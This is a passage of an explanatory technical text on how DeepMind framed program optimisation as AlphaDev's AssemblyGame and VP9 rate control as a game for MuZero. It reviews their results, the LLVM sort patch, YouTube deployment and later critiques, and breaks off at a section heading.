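Mankowitz and colleagues named their game AssemblyGame. Its state after t moves is a pair ⟨Pₜ, Zₜ⟩, where Pₜ is the program so far and Zₜ is the content of the registers and memory after running it on each test input. The game starts with an empty program, and each move appends one instruction from a chosen subset of the x86 instruction set, which Intel and AMD processors use. The player cannot delete an instruction or insert one earlier in the program.

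After each move, the game runs the program on all the tests and gives a reward based on how correct the output is and how fast the program is. The speed part is either a penalty for each added instruction or a measure of the program's latency, the time it takes to run. The game ends after a limited number of moves. The player wins if the program is correct and fast, and loses otherwise.

The game is hard because one wrong instruction can ruin an otherwise correct program. Mankowitz and colleagues also compare the size of the search space to that of chess, with 10¹²⁰ possible games, and Go, with 10⁷⁰⁰, but the comparison is loose because those figures are 580 orders of magnitude apart. The search space is far smaller for the smallest problem, sorting three items. The team counted roughly 10³² candidate programs when it proved by exhaustive search that no three-item sort has fewer than 17 instructions.

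The designers reduced the number of moves with six rules:

- Read memory locations in increasing order.
- Start using registers in increasing order.
- Never compare with a memory location or conditionally move a value into one.
- Read each memory location once and write to it once.
- Never use a register that doesn't yet hold a value.
- Never make two comparisons in a row.

Some of these rules remove instructions that are illegal or pointless, such as a second comparison straight after the first, which overwrites the flag before any instruction has used it. Others remove duplicate programs. For example, a program that uses four registers has 24 versions that differ only in which register has which role, and the rule on registers keeps one of them.

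The rule of reading each location once is different, because it forbids some programs that work and may be useful. A second load from memory can replace a copy between registers. The 17-instruction sort in the supplement by Mankowitz and colleagues does this by loading the third item twice. It also loads the first item last, and a longer program in the supplement makes two comparisons in a row. The published rules evidently didn't hold in that form for every program the team collected.

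AlphaDev plays the game with AlphaZero's search. A transformer, the type of network used in modern language models, processes the program as a sequence of instructions, and a simpler network processes the contents of the registers and memory. Because those contents show the effects of the instructions directly, the system doesn't have to learn what each instruction does. From the two networks' combined output, the system predicts move probabilities and two values, where AlphaZero predicts one. One output layer, or value head, predicts the reward for correctness, and the other predicts latency, trained on the measured running times of programs. Mankowitz and colleagues report that two heads worked substantially better than one when they rewarded real latency.

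AlphaDev's training was smaller in scale than AlphaZero's for chess. It used up to 16 TPU cores to train the network and up to 512 programs to play the games, and took at most two days.

### When a set of tests is enough

A finite set of tests can prove that a fixed-length sorting program works on every input. The program only copies and compares numbers, so what it does depends only on their order. For example, the inputs 9, 7, 2 and 300, 20, 1 set the same flags and trigger the same moves. Testing one example of each possible order is therefore enough.

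Three items have 13 possible orders: six in which all the items differ, six in which exactly two are equal, and one in which all are equal. The ties matter because a program might handle "less than" and "greater than" correctly but leave the wrong value in a register after "equal". It would then sort any three different numbers but fail on 5, 5, 2.

The number of possible orders grows quickly with the length of the list, and so does the computation needed for the reward. Classic sorting networks have a shortcut called the zero-one principle. A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones also sorts every list of numbers.

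| Items | Orders to test, with ties | Lists of zeros and ones |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 8 |
| 4 | 75 | 16 |
| 5 | 541 | 32 |
| 6 | 4,683 | 64 |
| 7 | 47,293 | 128 |
| 8 | 545,835 | 256 |

The principle fails for AssemblyGame. Mankowitz and colleagues give a program of 26 instructions that sorts all 16 lists of four zeros and ones but not the list 4, 3, 2, 1. Following its instructions by hand gives 2, 2, 3, 4, so the program loses the 1 and writes the 2 twice. If the team had tested only zeros and ones, AlphaDev could have won with this program, which is two instructions shorter than the best correct one they know.

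The principle fails because a conditional move can copy any value based on an unrelated comparison, whereas a comparator exchanges only the two values it has compared. The researchers proved that the principle holds if every conditional move handles only values that lie between the two values last compared. They also found a version of this condition that a computer can check using only zeros and ones. For lists of six to eight items, they restricted the moves accordingly, which cut the number of tests for eight items from 545,835 to 256. They acknowledge that this restriction could exclude the best program.

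Neither argument applies to programs that calculate. The team also trained AlphaDev to decode VarInt, a compact format for whole numbers in Google's data-exchange system Protocol Buffers. The decoder has to shift and add bits, so its behavior depends on the numbers themselves, and five bytes can encode more than four billion of them. The test set had 80 inputs, chosen to cover common uses. Passing them is good evidence, but a decoder could still fail on other inputs, so anyone who wants a guarantee has to verify it separately. For hash functions, which turn data into short codes for quick lookup, Mankowitz and colleagues suggest measuring quality by the number of collisions, when two inputs get the same code, which is a matter of degree that no list of tests can settle.

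### Length and speed

Counting instructions is quick and exact, but people want fast programs, and short ones aren't always fast. To test how well length predicts latency, the team generated many correct programs with a variant of AlphaDev that makes random changes, then measured their latency. For fixed-length sorts of three to seven items, the correlation was between 0.98 and 1.00, where 1 means that latency rises exactly in step with length. It was lower for variable-length sorts, which accept any list up to a maximum size and have to branch on its length. VarSort3, which sorts up to three items, had a correlation of 0.65, VarSort4 had −0.02, and VarSort5 had −0.68. For VarSort5, longer programs tended to be faster, so rewarding shorter programs would tend to favor slower ones.

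For these routines the designers rewarded measured latency. A measurement service ran each selected program 1,000 times on 10,000 random inputs per run, timing it with the processor's clock counter. The reward used the fifth percentile of the 1,000 readings. The researchers reasoned that most disturbances, such as another program interrupting the run, only slow a program down, so the fastest readings come closest to its true speed. They spread the measurements over ten machines during training and 100 for the final comparison with human-made programs.

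### The swap move and the copy move

AlphaDev's three-item sort saves one instruction by using the order the first comparator has established. The table traces the printed 17-instruction program on the input A = 9, B = 7, C = 2. M is a spare register.

| Instructions | What they do | Values |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Load B and C and put them in order, so that B ≤ C | B = 2, C = 7 |
| 2 | Copy C to M and load A | M = 7, A = 9 |
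| 3 | Compare A with C; put the smaller in M and the larger in C | M = 7, C = 9 |
| 1 | Store C as the last item | 9 |
| 3 | Compare A with B; if A ≤ B, copy B to M, otherwise copy B to A | A = 2, M = 7 |
| 2 | Store M as the middle item and A as the first | 2, 7, 9 |

The classic network differs in its last comparator, which compares B with the smaller of A and C, here 2 with 7. The program must first copy one of these values because the conditional moves will overwrite it. AlphaDev's program instead compares B with the original A, which is still in its register. Comparing 2 with 9 gives the same answer without a copy.

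The two programs always give the same answer. The classic program computes its first output as min(A, B, C), and AlphaDev's computes min(A, B). These are equal because the first comparator has already made B no greater than C. Mankowitz and colleagues call this shortcut the AlphaDev swap move. Without the first comparator, B and C would still be 7 and 2, so min(A, B) would be 7 and the 2 would never reach the front.

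The AlphaDev copy move uses the same kind of knowledge in a four-value part of the eight-item network. Earlier comparators guarantee that D is at least min(A, C), so the program can compute max(B, min(A, C)) instead of max(B, min(A, C, D)). For example, if A = 5, C = 8 and D = 6, the minimum is 5 with or without D. This also saves one instruction.

Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, compare the two moves to "move 37", a surprising move that DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo made in its match against a Go champion. The comparison is fair in that the shortcut looks like a mistake at first. But a person can prove either move correct in a line or two once somebody has pointed it out. The researchers found both by analyzing the programs that AlphaDev produced.

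### How AlphaDev compared with human programs

The table compares AlphaDev's programs with the human benchmarks. The times are readings of the clock counter.

| Routine | Instructions, human | Instructions, AlphaDev | Time, human | Time, AlphaDev | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 18 | 17 | | | |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 | | | |
| Sort 5 | 46 | 42 | | | |
| VarSort3 | 33 | 21 | 246,040 | 236,498 | 3.9% |
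| VarSort4 | 66 | 37 | 294,963 | 279,339 | 5.3% |
| VarSort5 | 115 | 63 | 331,198 | 312,079 | 5.8% |
| VarInt | 31 | 27 | 295,358 | 97,184 | 67% |

For the variable sorts, the lengths and times come from separate experiments, one rewarding short programs and the other fast ones, so the fastest programs are not the shortest. The variable sorts that DeepMind released as code have 25, 57 and 80 instructions, all longer than AlphaDev's shortest. Length is also a poor predictor of speed here. AlphaDev nearly halved the number of instructions in VarSort5, but its best time was only about 6% better than the benchmark's. The gains in time are small but larger than the measurement error, since the 95% confidence intervals for AlphaDev's programs and the benchmarks don't overlap.

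The human-written VarSort4 checks the length of the list and calls a separate network for two, three or four items. If the list has more than two items, AlphaDev's version sorts the first three. It then stops if there were only three; otherwise, it runs a simplified four-item sort that relies on the first three already being in order. For 6, 1, 9, 4, it first produces 1, 6, 9 and then only has to place the 4. The two longer cases share most of their instructions, which makes the program shorter and faster.

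VarInt gave the largest gain. The format stores seven bits of a number in each byte and uses the eighth, the continuation bit, to signal that another byte follows. The number 300 becomes the bytes 10101100 and 00000010. A typical decoder takes one instruction to test the continuation bit and another to clear it. AlphaDev's program does both by adding −128. The first byte is 172 in decimal, so the addition leaves 44, the value of the seven data bits, and sets a flag recording that the continuation bit was set. The second byte contributes 2 × 128 = 256, for a total of 300. The program has no branches and runs about three times as fast as the human benchmark on single values, subject to the caveat about its 80 tests.

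The team also tested AlphaDev on a programming contest problem, using a correct human solution as the benchmark. AlphaDev's program had 29 instructions to the human program's 13, but it ran 12% faster because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions. If the reward had been based on program length, AlphaDev's program would have scored far worse than the human one.

For lists of six, seven and eight items, the researchers' programs used three, two and one fewer instructions than the best sorting networks. To achieve this, they changed the tests, sped up the search by using MuZero's learned model in place of the exact effects of instructions, replaced the transformer with a network designed for graphs, and also trained on correct but inefficient programs. Mankowitz and Michi add that AlphaDev later found a hashing routine that was 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes,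 and that Google released it in its open-source library Abseil in 2023. They also concede that working in assembly becomes a limitation as programs grow.

### Into the C++ library

LLVM's library has to work on many kinds of processor, so the researchers worked out what AlphaDev's assembly programs for sorting three, four and five items were doing and rewrote them in C++. Gelmi (2022), a member of the AlphaDev team, submitted the result to LLVM on 24 January 2022 as *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, with a note that reinforcement learning had generated the functions.

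The reviewers treated the patch like any other. In the same discussion, Klauser (2022) called the benchmarks for four items "generally pretty bad" and asked whether anything could be done. LLVM's review page also has a request for more tests of the sort function as a whole, including its use on items that aren't plain numbers. C++ has no instruction for a conditional move, so the patch expresses it as a choice between two values and relies on the compiler to translate this without a branch. A reviewer wrote in LLVM's review thread (2022) that he saw no way to force the compiler to do so. Gelmi's patch was accepted into the library on 8 April 2022, more than a year before the paper appeared. According to Mankowitz and colleagues, it was the first change to these routines in over a decade.

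DeepMind announced speed-ups of up to 70% for short lists and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 items. The team's full measurements compare the new routines with the library's old ones, and the results depend heavily on the processor and the type of number. The table shows the change in running time, so a minus sign means faster.

| Processor | 4 items, 32-bit integers | 5 items, 32-bit integers | 262,144 items, 32-bit integers | 262,144 items, 64-bit integers | 262,144 items, floating-point numbers |
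|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake | −64% | −71% | −1.0% | −1.3% | +1.2% |
| ARMv8 | −58% | −61% | −1.7% | −0.5% | −1.6% |
| AMD Zen 2 | −70% | −70% | No significant change | −2.8% | −0.8% |

The 1.7% gain was measured on one processor with one type of number. On Intel's Skylake, sorting long lists of floating-point numbers (numbers with a fractional part) became slightly slower. The gain of 60 or 70% on short lists shrinks so much on long ones because a long sort spends most of its time moving items past pivots and in insertion sort, and the patch changed neither. Even a 1% gain can be worthwhile because programs call the library's routines trillions of times a day, by the researchers' estimate.

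Most of the improvement on short lists seems to come from replacing code that branches with sorting networks, which people had long known how to build. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the branchless code and the swap move, but the library's four-item sort, a plain network of five comparators with no swap move, sped up about as much as the other two. The five-item sort uses the swap move three times, which corresponds to a program of 43 instructions. The team preferred this to their 42-instruction program because it made for more efficient C++.

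The library uses the new routines only for plain numbers stored side by side in memory and sorted by the ordinary "less than" or "greater than". This keeps them close to the conditions under which the tests amount to a proof. A different optimization of the same sort function caused problems outside such conditions. It assumed that programmers' own comparison rules were consistent. Some weren't, which could make the function read memory beyond the end of the list, and the project withdrew that optimization from version 16, according to LLVM's change log.

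AlphaDev's routines have stayed in the library through later changes to the code around them. In August 2024, Klauser simplified the code that chooses between the branching and branchless versions. LLVM reversed the change in September because it reduced speed. Klauser (2024) restored it in October in *Reapply "[libc++] Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit"*, explaining that it slowed down small inputs but also repaired an earlier slowdown on larger ones. In August 2026, the sort file in LLVM's repository still contained all three routines, with the swap move under the name `__partially_sorted_swap`.

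Ashouri (2024), in *Refactor `__cond_swap` and `__partially_sorted_swap`*, proposed a small change to how the C++ version of AlphaDev's sort handles equal values, which he said would make the compiled three-item sort one instruction shorter on x86 processors. AlphaDev's own 17-instruction program was already as short as possible, but the compiler doesn't reproduce it exactly from the C++ code. The library's file still has the older definition.

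## How did MuZero turn video compression into a game?

AlphaDev had to test whether each sorting program was correct, but every video compression game ends in a video that plays. The results differ only in file size and picture quality. The designers' main difficulty was scoring that trade-off fairly across videos, because some are much harder to compress than others.

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev look for one excellent game, and people keep the algorithm it produces, whereas in video compression people keep the trained player because every new video is a new game. DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) contrasts board games, which typically have a single known environment, with YouTube, where the player must also handle videos that people upload after its training ends.

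### How VP9 spends its bits

VP9 is a video format that YouTube and other streaming services use widely, and libvpx is the open-source library that encodes it. To save space, the encoder cuts each frame into blocks and predicts each block from a frame it has already encoded or from other parts of the same frame. It converts the difference between the prediction and the original into frequency components, rounds each one to a multiple of a step size, and stores only these rounded values.

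The quantization parameter (QP), a whole number from 0 to 255, sets the step. Suppose four components are 37, −12, 4 and 1. With a step of 10 they become 40, −10, 0 and 0, which the encoder stores as 4, −1, 0 and 0. With a step of 4 they become 36, −12, 4 and 0, which it stores as 9, −3, 1 and 0. The finer step cuts the sum of squared errors from 30 to 2, but the larger stored numbers take more bits.

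Because frames copy from other frames, an error in one can spread to many. The encoder compresses a key frame without reference to any other frame, and later frames build on it. It also inserts alternate reference frames, which viewers never see and which are used only to predict other frames. Mao, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Rate Control for Video Encoding using Imitation Learning*, explain that a low QP for a key frame often lets the encoder use a high QP for the next few frames and still keep their quality high. How many bits to give such a frame depends on frames that the encoder hasn't reached yet.

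Rate control is the part of the encoder that assigns a QP to each frame. Google's *VP9 Bitrate Modes in Detail* lists four modes, of which Mandhane and colleagues used variable bitrate, which balances quality and bitrate over time within bitrate limits. In the first pass of its two-pass form, the encoder makes rough predictions for blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and records statistics for every frame, such as the size of the prediction errors, the amount of motion and the level of noise. In the second pass, it uses these statistics to place the key frames and hidden reference frames, then encodes the frames in order as the rate controller supplies the QP for each.

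The user sets a target bitrate for the whole clip. At 512 kilobits per second (kbps), a five-second clip of 150 frames has a budget of 2,560 kilobits. That averages about 17 kilobits per frame, but the controller can give some frames more than others.

The measure of quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which Mandhane and colleagues define as

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE).

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original video and those of the compressed one. An MSE of 20 gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 35.1 decibels (dB) and an MSE of 10 gives 38.1, so halving the error adds about 3 dB.

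PSNR depends on the average error over the whole clip, so a badly compressed stretch can lower it. In one hypothetical clip, a person talks for the first half and a sports highlight fills the second. If the halves have errors of 10 and 40, the average is 25 and the PSNR is 34.2 dB. If the controller moves some bits from the first half to the second, so that the errors become 14 and 28, the average falls to 21 and the PSNR rises to 34.9 dB. The controller has to save those bits before the difficult second half begins.

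### The rules of the game

| Part | In the rate-control game |
|---|---|
| Observation | First-pass statistics for every visible frame; the QP, PSNR and number of bits of each frame encoded so far; the position and type of the next frame; the clip's length; the target bitrate and the share of it already used |
| Action | A QP from 0 to 255 for the next frame |
| Transition rule | libvpx encodes the frame with that QP |
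| Reward | The PSNR of the whole clip, paid after the last frame |
| Constraint | The bitrate of the whole clip must not exceed the target |
| End condition | The encoder has no frames left |

Unlike the games in the earlier sections, this one has a constraint. It is a constrained Markov decision process, ⟨S, A, P, R, γ = 1, c, β⟩, where the cost function c gives the final bitrate and β is the target bitrate. The player has to maximize the expected return while keeping the expected cost at or below β.

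For each frame, the player gets 25 first-pass statistics instead of the picture itself. These describe how hard the frame is to predict, and Mandhane and colleagues took them from the earlier system by Mao and colleagues. The observations also leave out most of the encoder's internal state, some of which affects the rest of the game. Mao and colleagues therefore call the problem partially observable, though they add that libvpx's own controller works from the same information and that this information is enough for a good policy.

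There are only 256 possible moves each turn, so the network can give every move a probability, which was impossible in TensorGame. A 150-frame clip still has 256¹⁵⁰, or about 10³⁶¹, possible games, each a different sequence of QPs.

### Why the encoder's behavior is learned

The source code of libvpx defines this game's transition rule exactly. A planner could in principle use that code as AlphaZero uses the rules of chess, by running the encoder on every move it considers.

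Searching with the real encoder would be too slow. Mao and colleagues measured more than 300 milliseconds to encode one frame at libvpx's slowest and most efficient setting, whereas an Atari simulator runs about 6,000 steps a second. At 200 simulations per frame, a 150-frame clip would need 30,000 trial encodings, so a single game would take two and a half hours at 300 milliseconds per encoding. Mandhane and colleagues used a somewhat faster setting, but they needed millions of games.

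Traditional rate controllers use formulas to predict a frame's size from its QP. This is quick, but Mao and colleagues consider the models oversimplified. They note that libvpx compensates by trying QPs, halving the range each time, until it finds the one that gives the frame the intended size. Even a good formula for one frame would leave out how that frame's errors affect the frames that copy from it.

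MuZero predicts the effects of its moves with a learned dynamics model, whose hidden state is a list of 512 numbers. The model normally learns only from rewards, values and move probabilities, but in this game the reward comes once, at the end. The team therefore trained the network to make four more predictions: the PSNR and size of the frame just encoded, and the final PSNR and bitrate of the whole clip. The team reports that these were crucial because they gave the model direct feedback about what each QP does.

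### Why one penalty doesn't fit every video

A common way to handle a constraint is to turn it into a penalty and add it to the reward:

score = PSNR − λ × (bitrate − target).

The weight λ is the penalty, in decibels, for each extra kbps. The method works only if that penalty suits the video, as two invented clips with the same target and λ = 0.005 show.

- In a fast sports clip, each extra kbps near the target raises the PSNR by 0.008 dB. Overshooting by 50 kbps gains 0.4 dB and costs 0.25, so the player goes over budget.
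- In a clip of a person talking, each extra kbps adds only 0.002 dB. Saving 50 kbps loses 0.1 dB and earns 0.25, so the player leaves part of the budget unspent and the picture is worse than it could be.

Raising λ to 0.008 would stop the first player from overshooting but make the second use even fewer bits, and lowering it would have the opposite effect. The right λ also changes with the target, because extra bits improve quality less at higher bitrates. Mandhane and colleagues conclude that the game would need a separate λ for every combination of video and target. The standard remedy is to adjust λ during training while the policy is also changing, but this method is notoriously sensitive to how fast each one changes.

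To check, they trained a version of MuZero with such a penalty and otherwise nearly the same design. After several rounds of tuning, they got one stable run. It needed on average about 3.6 times the bitrate of libvpx's own controller to reach the same PSNR. It came within 5% of the target in only 0.68% of the test cases. It overshot by more than 5% in about a quarter of them and left more than 5% of the budget unused in nearly all the others.

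The result rules out this version of the penalty, but not penalties in general. Mao and colleagues had used a one-sided penalty, which penalized overshooting the target bitrate but didn't reward saving bits. With λ = 0.02, it kept the bitrate close to the target when an optimizer searched for the best QPs for one video at a time. Training one policy for all videos is harder because the policy has to infer each video's difficulty from the statistics.

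### Competing with its own record

Mandhane and colleagues replaced the penalty with a contest against the player's own recent results, a method they call self-competition. For each pair of a video and a target bitrate, the system keeps running averages of the player's PSNR and overshoot. The overshoot is the bitrate minus the target, so it is negative when the clip stays below the target. The team calls the resulting player MuZero-RC, for "rate controller".

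Let P and O be the PSNR and overshoot of a new game, and P̄ and Ō the recorded averages. The return is

sgn(P − P̄) × [O ≤ 0 and Ō ≤ 0] − sgn(max(O, 0) − max(Ō, 0)).

The function sgn gives +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero, and the square bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. If the new game and the record are both within budget, the second term is zero and the one with the better PSNR wins. If either is over budget, the first term is zero and the one with the smaller overshoot wins. The table shows the calculation for three invented games.

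| Case | Record | New game | Quality term | Overshoot term | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both within budget | 38.0 dB, 4 kbps under | 38.3 dB, 2 kbps under | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| New overshoot | 38.0 dB, 4 kbps under | 39.0 dB, 6 kbps over | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Smaller overshoot than before | 38.5 dB, 20 kbps over | 37.6 dB, 6 kbps over | 0 | +1 | +1 |

The player loses in the second case even though the picture is one decibel better, and wins in the third even though the clip is still over budget and looks worse than before. It therefore learns to meet the budget first and then improve the picture.

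After each game, the record becomes 0.1 times its old value plus 0.9 times the latest result, so the player competes mostly against its previous attempt. After the second case, the record is 38.9 dB and 5 kbps over budget. The player wins its next game on that clip if it overshoots by less than 5 kbps, whatever the PSNR. Once the record is back within budget, PSNR counts again.

The contest doesn't need a λ matched to the difficulty of the video. A sports clip that reaches 30 dB and a talking head that reaches 45 dB both receive a return of +1 or −1, because each result is compared only with past results on the same video. However, the return ignores the size of a win, so a gain of 0.01 dB counts as much as a gain of 1 dB.

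The formula gives a return of 0 for an exact tie, but the pseudocode that Mandhane and colleagues published counts ties as wins. In the bin-packing puzzles of ranked reward, counting ties as wins would have let the player win without improving. Ties should be rare in video compression, since changing one frame's QP usually changes both the PSNR and the bitrate slightly.

The team also trained a variant, Augmented MuZero-RC, which replaces the PSNR in the contest with PSNR − 0.005 × overshoot. The factor is roughly the average PSNR gain, in decibels, from each extra kbps across the training clips. Suppose the record is 38.0 dB at 4 kbps under budget, which scores 38.02. A new game with 37.9 dB at 40 kbps under budget scores 38.1 and wins, but it would lose under the original rule. The variant therefore rewards the player for saving bits when it can't improve the picture. It again applies the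 same trade-off between bitrate and quality to all videos, but only to compare games that have already met the constraint.

### Training with search, playing without it

The training set was 20,000 randomly chosen 480p clips, each three to seven seconds long. The system picked a clip and one of five target bitrates between 256 and 768 kbps, chose each QP with MuZero's search, and had libvpx encode the clip. The search runs 200 simulations and there are 256 QPs, so it cannot try them all and depends on the network to rank them.

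Training generated 400 million frames in 15 hours, using six TPUs and 3,000 CPU cores that ran the encoder. If an average clip has about 150 frames, that is about 2.7 million games, or 27 for each of the 100,000 combinations of clip and target. Each combination needs several games before its record becomes a useful opponent, so the amount of play grows in proportion to the number of combinations. Mandhane and colleagues concede that the method might not scale well to very large training sets, and suggest training a network to predict the records instead.

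The team switched the search off for the tests because rate control has to be quick in practice. At each move, the controller evaluated the position once and took the QP to which the policy network gave the highest probability. The search contributed only during training, by producing better training targets. The team published no results for the same controller with its search left on, so the effect of switching it off on picture quality is unknown.

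The test videos came from a public collection of YouTube uploads made for compression research. The researchers resized them to 480p and cut them into 3,062 five-second clips. They encoded each clip at nine targets, four of which had not appeared in training, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

### Smaller files at the same PSNR

The main measure is the BD-rate, the average difference in bitrate between two encoders at equal measured quality. The nine encodings of a clip give a curve of quality against bitrate for each controller, and the BD-rate averages the bitrate gap between the curves over the quality range they share. If libvpx needs 500 kbps to reach 38 dB and the new controller needs 475, the gap at that point is −5%. The table gives average BD-rates relative to libvpx's own controller, with the standard error over the five seeds.

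| Measure of quality | MuZero-RC | Augmented MuZero-RC |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | −4.72% ± 0.32 | −6.28% ± 0.19 |
| SSIM | −3.68% ± 0.33 | −5.11% ± 0.24 |
| VMAF | −0.53% ± 0.21 | −1.88% ± 0.12 |

SSIM compares the structure of two images, and VMAF is a measure Netflix developed to approximate viewers' judgments. Both come closer to perceived quality than PSNR. Most of the saving disappears under VMAF, and for the basic version the remaining saving is only about two and a half times its standard error. The team trained the player on PSNR alone, a proxy for what viewers see, and suggests using VMAF instead in future work.

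Mao and colleagues give a rough idea of how much improvement is possible. Their optimizer, which searched for the best QPs separately for each of 1,600 videos, beat libvpx by 13% on average in BD-rate. They used different videos and a slower encoder setting, so the figure isn't a strict upper limit for MuZero-RC.

The controllers also kept to their budgets more often, as the next table shows for all test cases.

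| Share of test cases | libvpx | MuZero-RC | Augmented MuZero-RC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any overshoot | 64.00% | 20.34% | 16.10% |
| Overshoot above 5% of the target | 6.13% | 2.04% | 2.25% |
| Bitrate within 5% of the target | 71.34% | 84.14% | 70.12% |

The first row makes the difference look larger than it is in practice. Mandhane and colleagues consider small overshoots harmless, and most of libvpx's were small. On overshoots above 5%, the two new controllers did about three times as well as libvpx. In the last row, the player using the augmented rule hits the target less often than the basic version, as one would expect, since it can win by saving bits.

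The team examined individual clips to see where the gains came from. In one, MuZero-RC lowered the quality of the first 60 frames to improve the more complex frames that followed. In another, it used more bits on a reference frame, which improved all the frames after it. A third clip changed scene at the very end. libvpx had run out of bits by then and encoded the last frames poorly, whereas MuZero-RC had saved some of its bits over the first 140 frames.

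Some of MuZero's choices contradicted engineers' habits. *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* (Kahn, 2022) reports a rule of thumb that the first frame of a scene and a reference frame about ten frames later should both get as many bits as possible. Chenjie Gu, one of the researchers, told Kahn that MuZero often found that giving that many bits to one of the two was enough. Mao and colleagues had seen their optimizer make similar savings on key and reference frames in 2020, so the discovery didn't depend on MuZero.

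### The controller on YouTube

On 11 February 2022, DeepMind announced that the controller had gone into production "on a portion of YouTube's live traffic" and had reduced the bitrate by an average of 4% across a large and diverse set of videos. "Live traffic" presumably means real use rather than live broadcasts, because two-pass encoding needs the complete video in advance. On the same day, Anton Zhernov, a team member, told Kahn that the system was in use on most, but not all, YouTube videos. Neither account gives the number of videos.

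The company reported the 4% figure itself and didn't specify in its announcement which measure of quality it held constant. The figure is somewhat below the savings in the tests, as expected, since those covered only short clips at one resolution and a narrow range of bitrates. Even so, 4% matters to a service of YouTube's size, and viewers don't need to install anything because the controller produces ordinary VP9 video, which existing players can decode.

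In production, MuZero often used its bits on the transitions in slideshow-style videos and left too few for the slides, and YouTube's engineers corrected this with hard-coded rules for such videos, according to Kahn.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the controller as replacing one narrow decision inside an existing encoder. libvpx still chooses how to split and predict the blocks and writes the file, and the controller influences these steps only through the QP.

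Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) repeated the 4% figure and reported that MuZero now also helped decide how the encoder groups frames and which frames it uses as references. It claimed further savings from this but gave no number. An undated company page, *AlphaZero and MuZero*, still describes MuZero in the present tense as helping to compress YouTube videos.

The encoders' public code offers only indirect evidence of what has happened since. libvpx has accepted outside rate controllers since March 2021. In version 1.16, according to Debian's *vpx_ext_ratectrl.h*, such a controller can set the QP, the grouping of frames and a multiplier that weighs bits against errors, or return −1 in place of a QP to leave that decision to libvpx's own controller. Release notes in the Chromium repository show that libvpx began passing more detailed statistics about groups of frames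 to outside controllers in January 2024. *Add APIs to allow external rate control*, an Alliance for Open Media change with files marked 2025, adds a nearly identical interface to the main open-source encoder for AV1, the successor to VP9. None of this code mentions MuZero, so it is evidence that a learned controller could plug into both encoders but not that YouTube runs one there today.

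## Was the learned search needed, or did the formulation do most of the work?

In each of the three systems, people designed the game and the player learned to play it, so a good result could come mainly from the design or from the learning. Researchers can test how much the learning added by putting a simpler player into the same game, and how much depends on the design by seeing whether a simple player succeeds in a redesigned game. They have tried both for sorting and matrix multiplication, but much less for video compression.

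### Random changes in place of a neural network

Mankowitz and colleagues ran the first such test on their own system. They built AlphaDev-S, which replaces AlphaDev's learning with a stochastic search that makes random changes to a program. Each step adds an instruction, swaps two, or replaces all or part of one. Programs score better when they put more items in the right place and when they are shorter. If the new program has the best score so far, the search accepts the change with high probability, and otherwise it rejects it. AlphaDev-S used the same instructions, pruning rules and correctness tests as AlphaDev, and at least as much computing power and time.

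AlphaDev-S's results depended heavily on its starting program. When it started from an empty program, as AlphaDev does, it never found a correct sort for three, four or five items. With a sorting network as a warm start, it found programs as short as AlphaDev's for all three sizes and needed less computation. On the variable-length sorts, which have to branch, it failed again from an empty program, and with a warm start it produced slower programs than AlphaDev's.

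The paper also reports that AlphaDev examined at most 12 million programs, while AlphaDev-S examined up to 31 trillion. Since AlphaDev-S had at least as much computing time, AlphaDev must have used something like two and a half million times as much computation on each program. The learned search is far more selective, but that doesn't mean it uses less computation overall.

In the variable-length comparison, AlphaDev and AlphaDev-S differ in both how they search and what they optimize. Timing a program after every random change would have been too slow, so AlphaDev-S minimized length, and the team timed its correct programs at the end. But length is a poor guide to speed for VarSort4 and VarSort5. AlphaDev could optimize for speed because its network had learned to predict it. The researchers prefer to explain AlphaDev's advantage by the poor exploration of random changes. Their map of the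 programs visited for VarSort5 shows that AlphaDev-S stayed near its starting point, while AlphaDev explored more widely. Both explanations could be right, and one way to separate them would be to give AlphaDev-S the same speed predictions.

### Shorter programs under other rules

AlphaDev's gains on fixed-length sorts depended on its designers' decision, made before any training, to let the player choose single instructions. Mathematicians already knew the minimum number of comparators a sorting network needs for small lists, which is three for three items, five for four and nine for five. Harder (2020) extended these results to twelve items in *An Answer to the Bose–Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels*. A player choosing comparators could not have beaten the classic networks at these sizes. Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015) had also generated branch-free code for short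 lists from sorting networks eight years before AlphaDev, in *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*.

Other rules allow still shorter programs. The AlphaDev paper states that no program with fewer than 17 instructions sorts three items, but Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, gives two counterexamples. One uses a loop to save space and has 14 instructions. The other has 15 instructions and no branches. It makes all three comparisons and combines the results into a number that selects one of eight columns in a small table. The column lists where each item belongs. For the input 9, 7, 2, it puts the 9 last, the 7 in the middle and the 2 first.

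Neither program is allowed in AssemblyGame. The loop version compares a register with a memory location, which the pruning rules forbid, and the table version needs arithmetic instructions and stored data. The proof of 17 therefore depends on the instructions and rules that the AlphaDev team chose, although its wording omits this condition. As printed, the table version would also turn 1, −1, 0 into 0, 1, −1, because its arithmetic reads the processor's carry flag, which ignores signs.

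Neri's speed test is the more serious challenge. He wrote the ordinary three-comparator network in plain C, and two common compilers translate it into 18 instructions. He timed it against AlphaDev's 17-instruction program on 32,768 inputs, each in an order picked at random from the 13 possible ones. After he subtracted the time spent reading the inputs, AlphaDev's program took 6% to 29% longer than the C version, depending on the processor and compiler. He thinks someone had very likely written the same C version before.

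The test covers only three items and uses AlphaDev's routine as fixed assembly code, which a compiler can't rearrange to suit the surrounding program, so it doesn't show that the C++ version in LLVM's library is slow. But it weakens the paper's assumption that shorter branch-free programs are faster, at least when the difference is one instruction.

### Searching without learning

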